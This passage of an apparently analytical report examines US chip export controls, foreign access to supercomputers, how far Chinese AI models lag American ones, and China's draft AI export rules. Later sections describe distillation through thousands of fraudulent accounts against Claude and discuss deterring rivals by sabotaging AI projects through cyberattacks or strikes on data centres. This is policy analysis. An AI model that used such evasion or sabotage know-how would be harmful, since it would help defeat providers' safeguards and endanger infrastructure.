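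Rhodium Group describes a different approach, in which Washington would steer Chinese customers towards American cloud companies. The United States would keep the revenue and the ability to cut customers off, but Chinese developers would still get the computing power. The choice depends mainly on whether Washington wants to deny China computing power or control China's supply of it.

### Winning time on American supercomputers

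Public supercomputers allocate most of their time without charging for it. INCITE, the largest programme for Frontier and Aurora, has traditionally distributed about 60% of their time. It holds one competition a year and accepts proposals from universities, companies and laboratories anywhere in the world. Scientists in the field judge whether the research is important, while staff at the computing centres check that the code runs well on thousands of nodes and needs such a large machine.

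A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, favours the Department of Energy's own priorities, which can include the Genesis Mission. The directors of the two centres distribute the remaining computing time, often in small amounts to teams preparing a larger proposal. Users who receive time for free must publish their results, but companies that want to keep theirs secret can pay the full cost.

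The centres measure awards in node-hours, each being the use of one node for an hour. A million node-hours on Frontier is a large award, but it equals about four and a half days on the whole machine. At the speeds estimated earlier, that is 0.4% of the computation in a frontier training run.

Since El Capitan moved to a classified network, its users have come mainly from the three weapons laboratories. There is no open competition for time on it, and users need a security clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. Livermore runs unclassified research on Tuolumne, a much smaller machine of the same design. Researchers elsewhere can use methods developed on El Capitan when the laboratories publish them, but they cannot repeat the classified calculations.

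### Vetting foreign users

A foreign scientist can use Frontier or Aurora, but only after the laboratory approves the project and the person. Applicants disclose their citizenship and employer, and their institution signs an agreement with the laboratory. Department of Energy rules require a review of foreign nationals' access even to unclassified work, with stricter checks for sensitive subjects and for citizens of certain countries. Projects that use export-controlled software or data further restrict who may take part.

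These checks work differently from the chip controls. A Chinese citizen at an American university can in principle get an account on Frontier for open research, but a Chinese company needs a licence to buy the accelerators Frontier uses. The laboratory knows who the user is, can see which programs run, and can close the account. A seller loses most of that control once a chip leaves the country.

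Congress has set stricter access rules for the weapons laboratories. The defence act for fiscal 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from those laboratories' non-public areas without a waiver. The ban does not cover Oak Ridge or Argonne, where Frontier and Aurora are, because those laboratories belong to the Department of Energy's Office of Science.

### Europe and China

European eligibility depends mainly on where an applicant's organisation is, not on nationality. EuroHPC, which paid about half the cost of JUPITER, awards about half of its computing time to researchers in the European Union and in countries that take part in the relevant EU programmes. German institutions distribute the rest. An Indian physicist working in Munich can therefore apply, but a German physicist at a university in Texas usually needs a European partner to lead the project. INCITE does not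 require applicants to work in the United States.

EuroHPC is also more open to small companies. Its "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support, offer start-ups free computing time to develop AI products. Small requests can take only days, while an INCITE award starts half a year after the proposal. The shorter wait matters in AI research, where a question can become outdated within months.

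China publishes much less about how it allocates computing time. Its national centres serve universities, state institutes and companies, and in 2024 the government launched an online marketplace, the National Supercomputing Internet, that sells time at many of them. Papers show that scientists outside the Shenzhen centre have used all or most of LineShine, but not how the centre chose those projects, what the users paid or how many other projects it turned down.

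An American who wanted to use LineShine would also face restrictions at home. The Shenzhen centre is on the Entity List, so sending it unpublished software from the United States could require a licence, though published software is generally exempt. Joint projects are therefore easier with open-source programs than with the specialised, unpublished codes that tend to need an exascale machine.

### Who is left out

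Peer review favours teams that already have efficient software for large machines. A small university group may have a good idea but no programmer to move its code to AMD or Intel accelerators. The group can apply for discretionary time to prepare, but the work can take years and does little for a doctoral student who needs publications.

AI safety researchers also fit the system badly because many of their experiments need a few accelerators at short notice for weeks, whereas schedulers on the largest machines favour short jobs on thousands of nodes. These experiments involve training dozens of slightly different small models, or repeatedly querying a finished model and examining its internal calculations. Even with unlimited computing time, researchers would not have the weights of the best commercial models, so they would still have to rely on open models such as Apertus.

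The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to fill this gap. In 2023, a federal task force proposed giving it $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, which gives US-based researchers and teachers access to public computers, commercial clouds, datasets and models. The pilot's first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI, including testing models and explaining their outputs.

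Much of the pilot depends on donations. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and AI's effects on society. At $2 an hour, Microsoft's pledge would pay for 10 million hours on an H100, as much computing as Colossus 2 can do in about nine hours. That is enough for hundreds of modest academic projects, but not for independent researchers to reproduce the training of a company's best model. Donors can also decide which services to offer, which is awkward for research that might criticise them.

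In 2025 the foundation sought an operator for a permanent NAIRR centre, offering up to $35 million. That money would go more to coordination and user support than to new chips. Britain has gone further in dedicating hardware to academic AI research with Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The government's AI Security Institute has priority access to the national programme that includes the machine. Isambard-AI has about 0.5% of Colossus 2's computing power.

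### The cost to scientific collaboration

Almost no direct evidence shows how limits on supercomputer access affect science. Laboratories do not routinely publish how many foreign applicants they reject, and nobody can count the projects that scientists never proposed because they expected a refusal. The available studies concern wider tensions between the United States and China.

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country, probably mainly because of federal investigations of researchers with Chinese ties. Scientists with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. Still, American supercomputing centres recruit from the same group, so they could lose users and staff to fear of investigation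 even where the formal rules allow access.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses publications to compare American biomedical researchers who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators elsewhere. After investigations began in 2018, researchers with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others. This is better evidence of harm than opinions are, but biomedicine uses supercomputers less than physics or climate science does, and the study does not separate the effect of losing shared equipment from that of losing colleagues.

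The United States and China also narrowed their official cooperation when they renewed their science agreement in December 2024, limiting it to basic research and leaving out critical technologies such as AI. This division could hurt climate modelling, because both countries now run global models with kilometre-sized cells. Scientists could learn which errors come from a particular model by running the same cases on LineShine and Frontier and comparing the results. They can do much of this by exchanging output files, without accounts on each other's machines.

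## Do the restrictions slow a rival's progress in advanced AI?

The restrictions probably slow Chinese AI developers by months rather than years, though nobody has measured the effect directly. The case for them has four premises: frontier AI needs a great deal of computing power, the controls reduce how much a rival has, having less slows its progress, and the time gained makes the world, or at least the United States, safer. The evidence is strongest on the need for computing power and weakest on safety.

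### How much computing power does frontier AI need?

Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre, one of the largest in China, would take about four months to complete a frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 operations at 35% utilisation. It would need more than two years to perform the roughly 3 × 10^27 operations that Colossus 2 could perform in three months. China can therefore train a frontier model of modest size at home, but it cannot match the largest runs American companies could make.

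Chinese officials also use the amount of training computation to identify advanced models. According to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, they proposed export controls on AI models in October 2026, and one criterion is training with at least 10^26 operations. A run of that size would occupy about 37,000 H100s for three months.

Better methods keep lowering the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months. DeepSeek's V3 fits the estimate well. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4, did better on most standard tests, and took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. But DeepSeek published its methods, and developers with more chips can use them too. Efficiency gains therefore reduce the computation needed to match an old frontier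 model without necessarily bringing anyone closer to the current one.

Developers need chips to run experiments and serve users as well as to train models. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, cites the computing researcher Lennart Heim, who accepts that China can still develop competitive individual models because frontier training uses only a fraction of total capacity. A chip shortage might therefore limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve well before it lowers the performance of China's best model.

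### How much have the controls taken away?

The United States had about seven times as much AI computing power as China at the end of 2025, but the controls caused only part of that difference. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and a few other newly restricted destinations had usually provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. China now has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, including Chinese chips. If it had kept a 20% share, the United States would have about three times as much as China.

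Chinese companies could have afforded many more chips. In 2025 Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, enough to build eight data centres like Huawei's at Horinger. But China's government has also discouraged companies from buying foreign chips, so the US restrictions did not cause the whole shortfall.

Chinese chips have not filled the gap, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. The United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory as well as finished chips. The restrictions on machines and memory may matter more in the long run, because they limit how quickly China can replace the chips it cannot buy.

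Smugglers have replaced some of the chips that the restrictions block. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power. These estimates are uncertain because researchers have to infer the amount of smuggling from court cases, press reports and mismatched customs records.

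Prosecutors have found only a small part of the smuggled chips. Sun mentions Operation Gatekeeper, which broke up a $160 million smuggling network in December 2025, and a $2.5 billion case announced in March 2026. Assuming $40,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of the server, the two cases together involved about 66,000 H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

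Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, perhaps a million H100-equivalents or more, which would raise the computing power available to them by about half. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, the controls moved many of these chips to other countries, but Chinese developers could still use them.

### What Chinese developers report

Several leading Chinese developers have described a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less computing power for training. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal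 to research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

Executives may blame chips for results that have other causes, so companies' actions are better evidence than their executives' statements. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it probably didn't turn customers away by choice. Popular launches have strained American companies too, but those companies can buy or rent more of the best chips.

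Moonshot then planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, which would let other organisations run the model on their own chips. Open release is partly a way for developers to work around a shortage of computing power.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The smallest recent estimate of the gap is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through their developers. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open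 model.

Epoch AI, using a different general index, found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. The difference in ability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies the best of them in October 2026 as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

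CAISI (2026), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, compared the two countries directly and found China about eight months behind. It fitted a statistical model to the results of 16 benchmarks. In this model, an AI system's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between the system's ability and the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

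| Assessment | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | best open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | two Chinese open models and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | best open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | best Chinese and American models, five fields | 8 months |

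Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It nearly matched the American models in mathematics, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software into another programming language. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so private tests are a better guide to general ability. CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, which might raise suspicions of bias, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

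### Why these gaps do not measure the controls

Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, so export controls cannot explain Ergo's lag. Developers also differ in talent, spending and aims. American companies may have unreleased models that would widen the gap.

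A gap of three or eight months does not show how large the gap would have been without controls. Without them, China might have caught up, or it might have been just as far behind for other reasons.

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how far a rival with less computing power lags behind. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year. The computing power of the largest sites grows about 3.3-fold a year, so developers' effective computing power grows about 9.3-fold a year. If a rival uses the same methods and has 1/R as much computing power, growing at the same rate, its lag in years is log R / log 9.3.

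Every halving of a rival's computing power adds just under four months to its lag. A sevenfold disadvantage means a lag of about ten and a half months, while the threefold disadvantage that China might have had without controls means about six. On these assumptions, the controls delayed China by a little over four months, and smuggling made up about two months.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is surprised that the leading closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have (quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*). The formula makes this less surprising, because a constant ratio of computing power produces a constant lag, not a growing one. Lambert also thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert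 expects closed models to gain from training directly on user feedback, which developers with few chips and few users would find hard to copy.

The calculation leaves out a lot and predicts a longer lag than any of the studies found, partly because it counts only chips located in China. If Chinese developers rent another million H100-equivalents abroad, the predicted lag falls to about eight months. This matches CAISI's result, but some of the agreement is luck because the figures are very rough and come from different dates.

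A better test would use sudden changes in access to chips. The H20 halt from April to July 2025 was one, and the 17 February 2027 deadline for large overseas rentals could be another. Researchers could compare the progress of Chinese developers that depended on the affected chips with that of developers that already used Chinese chips or had large stockpiles, before and after each change. They would need private benchmarks, and a comparison group of developers outside China to account for shared progress. Even then, a modest effect would be hard to distinguish from chance, because leading developers release only a few major models a year and training takes months.

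### Learning from other models' outputs

Chinese developers can also catch up by distillation, in which they send a stronger model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. This saves them much of the trial and error needed to find good solutions and ways of reasoning. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

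Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the companies gained. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2% of the text used to train the Swiss model Apertus. Distillation therefore cannot replace the main part of training, but good examples help most in the later stages, when a general model learns to write software or use tools.

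Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain why the measured gaps are smaller than expected from the difference in computing power. A developer that relies mainly on distillation still has to wait for another company's model to appear. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, and a developer short of chips has more reason to use it.

### CSIS's argument for judging controls by AI

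CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, argues that the controls are meant to limit China's AI, so a new Chinese chip does not by itself show that they have failed. Harithas also considers national totals of AI accelerators a poor measure, and gives more weight to whether China can gather enough of them for one developer to match the American leaders. The essay forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled ones.

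Counting chips overstates China's computing power. China's total includes 1.9 million Nvidia chips made to comply with the export controls, mainly H20s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's low-precision speed, so 1.9 million H20s would equal about 285,000 H100s by that measure.

Harithas thought that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, and could scale up to match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips or even a million. So far its largest sites have fallen well short of that. Zhangbei has little more computing power than the leading American site had in mid-2024. So China is roughly two years behind in the size of its largest site, but less than a year behind in its models.

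Harithas expects controls to work mainly in the long run, when a single model may need millions of chips and a mixture of smuggled, downgraded and domestic ones will not be enough. If so, the small gap in 2026 does not mean the controls have failed, but the argument is hard to test before about 2030. It also depends on the assumption that training will keep needing larger clusters, and Harithas accepts that China might find methods that need less computing power or work across several sites.

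On this view, LineShine matters very little, because its capacity for AI training is less than a tenth of Zhangbei's. It shows that a Chinese institution can put many domestic processors in one machine, the ability that worries Harithas, but at a scale far too small for frontier AI.

### The Lawfare argument that controls strengthen dependence on the state

Sun argues that tighter controls strengthen the system that drives China's AI companies. When foreign chips are scarce, companies rely more on domestic chips subsidised by local governments. This makes them more dependent on the state and gives them more reason to follow its priorities. They also look for new abilities wherever they can, including through distillation. Washington responds with tighter controls, and the process repeats. Sun calls the companies' behaviour "alignment", meaning that they anticipate what the government wants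 without needing orders, rather than that their AI systems are aligned with human values.

The subsidies favour Chinese chips. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 40% of the cost of computing on domestic chips and 30% on others, while Hangzhou refunds 30% and 20%. A company in Yizhuang would therefore pay 60% of the price for domestic chips and 70% for others, which offsets a price up to 17% higher for the same work. That is too little to overcome a large disadvantage in speed or software. Scarcity of foreign chips must therefore be the main reason companies use domestic ones, which supports Sun's claim that the controls strengthen the effect.

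Chinese companies' behaviour gives limited support to the argument that the controls push China towards domestic chips. They have paid for smuggled Nvidia chips and signed long contracts to rent chips abroad, which suggests that many still prefer American chips when they can get them. Beijing would probably have promoted domestic chips even without the controls, as it did for supercomputers before 2015.

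Sun notes that the process works only while domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models, and thinks they still are. But greater dependence on the state does not speed up AI progress. A country can become more self-reliant and still fall behind, because its companies use slower chips and spend time rewriting software for them. To show that controls backfire, Sun would need evidence that the extra investment in Chinese chips adds more computing power than the controls remove. The seven-to-one American advantage suggests that the investment has not yet done so.

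LineShine is better evidence for Sun's argument than for an argument about AI capability. Its designers replaced American processors, networking and much of the software with Chinese equivalents, and other Chinese customers may benefit from their experience. But a public computing centre built it, mainly for science, so it is weak evidence of what a private developer like Moonshot would choose, since such a company has to attract customers and control costs.

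### Does a longer lead make AI safer?

A state that is further ahead can slow down for safety tests without losing its lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) formalise this in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety work takes time, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. At 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a safe victory by the rival as bad as a disaster.

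If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to 100%. At any higher level, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 40%. Extending the lead to 0.3 raises that to 60%. But if the measures that extend the lead also raise enmity to 0.75, the level falls back to 40%.

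The model therefore supports controls only if they widen the lead proportionally more than they increase hostility. Nobody can measure hostility between states in these units, but the example shows why a longer lead is not enough. The leader also has to use the extra time well. An American company that is eight months ahead of Chinese developers may be only weeks ahead of an American competitor. Without regulation or an agreement among American companies, they would probably spend much of the time gained building stronger models.

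In cybersecurity, even a few months' delay can help defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If open models are six or seven months behind closed ones, software makers can use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can download equally capable models. The delay helps whether or not export controls caused it, but it offers no protection if someone steals the closed model's weights.

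Scarcity might also push a lagging developer to skip safety work, but there is little direct evidence that it has. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety as one reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly done so, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). This is only one case, but it is some evidence against the idea that developers under pressure will always rush.

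### Secrecy and agreements

Controls give China good reasons to hide its chips and suppliers. Harithas expects China to conceal its factories' output, and suggests that it could disguise a large data centre's electricity use by building the centre at an aluminium smelter. The United States might then discover major advances one or two years late. China has kept its supercomputers only partly secret, since Chinese scientists published OceanLight's speed within a year of its reported start.

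Smuggling also makes any future agreement to limit AI training harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know roughly how many chips each side had. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. An inspector who could not narrow that range might miss enough chips to equip the world's largest AI data centre.

The controls could make an agreement to limit AI training easier to negotiate but harder to verify. A country that is short of chips might accept limits on its training in exchange for more of them. Legal chip sales and rentals leave records that governments could use to check compliance, but as China switches to its own chips, inspectors would instead need access to Chinese factories or some way to confirm their output from outside.

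### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state able to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI would do so. A threatened state could spy on the rival's project, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would gain much from rushing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

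They also recommend tracking AI chips as strictly as enriched uranium, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But controls that aim to keep China permanently behind are hard to reconcile with their idea of deterrence, because a larger American lead gives China a stronger motive for sabotage. Colossus 2 is a conspicuous target.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question the analogy between nuclear deterrence and a strategy of preventive strikes on AI projects. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a preventive strike targets a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Such a strike could start a war and might only delay the project.

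Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that states could miss a real breakthrough or could attack because of a false alarm. An efficient new training method would not show up in satellite images. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, sees more promise in deterrence but argues that states would need clearer limits, set early enough to leave time to react. Secrecy makes these problems worse. Outsiders still do not know who manufactured LineShine's processors, even though China entered the machine in a public ranking.

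### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26.

According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for uses such as defence. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any of three conditions: training with at least 10^26 operations, at least two trillion parameters, or abilities that rank in the world's top ten. 荣 names Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above the parameter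 threshold.

The controls would apply when a Chinese company installed a restricted model abroad or transferred the technology behind it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not apply to foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. American rules, by contrast, restrict chips and now large rentals of computing power. Technology that is already public is exempt, including the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not the closed ERNIE 5.0. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, so a company might still need permission to publish its next large model.

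China's commerce ministry calls the draft routine and says it is not aimed at any country, but Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western restrictions. 荣 emphasises a more specific cause, the sale of the AI company Manus, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to abandon the deal, and Manus confirmed in August that it was over. The draft would give officials clearer grounds for stopping such transfers in advance.

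China had another reason to act, because its officials worry about AI that can write malicious software. The ministry says that some of the controls are meant to prevent misuse. The United States has similar concerns, and in June 2026 it temporarily made Anthropic bar foreigners from two of its strongest models. According to the Trivium China Podcast, Beijing is limiting the spread of Chinese open models abroad just as Washington moves to limit their entry into the United States.

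Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, warned that Washington might respond to China's proposed export controls with further restrictions of its own, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). But the dispute has not stopped the two governments from cooperating on safety. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and they had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

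The public comment period ended on 15 November 2026. If the final rules discourage Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their best models, outside researchers will lose much of their ability to test China's models, and attackers will lose access to them too. The gap between open and closed models could then widen even if Chinese AI progressed as fast as before.
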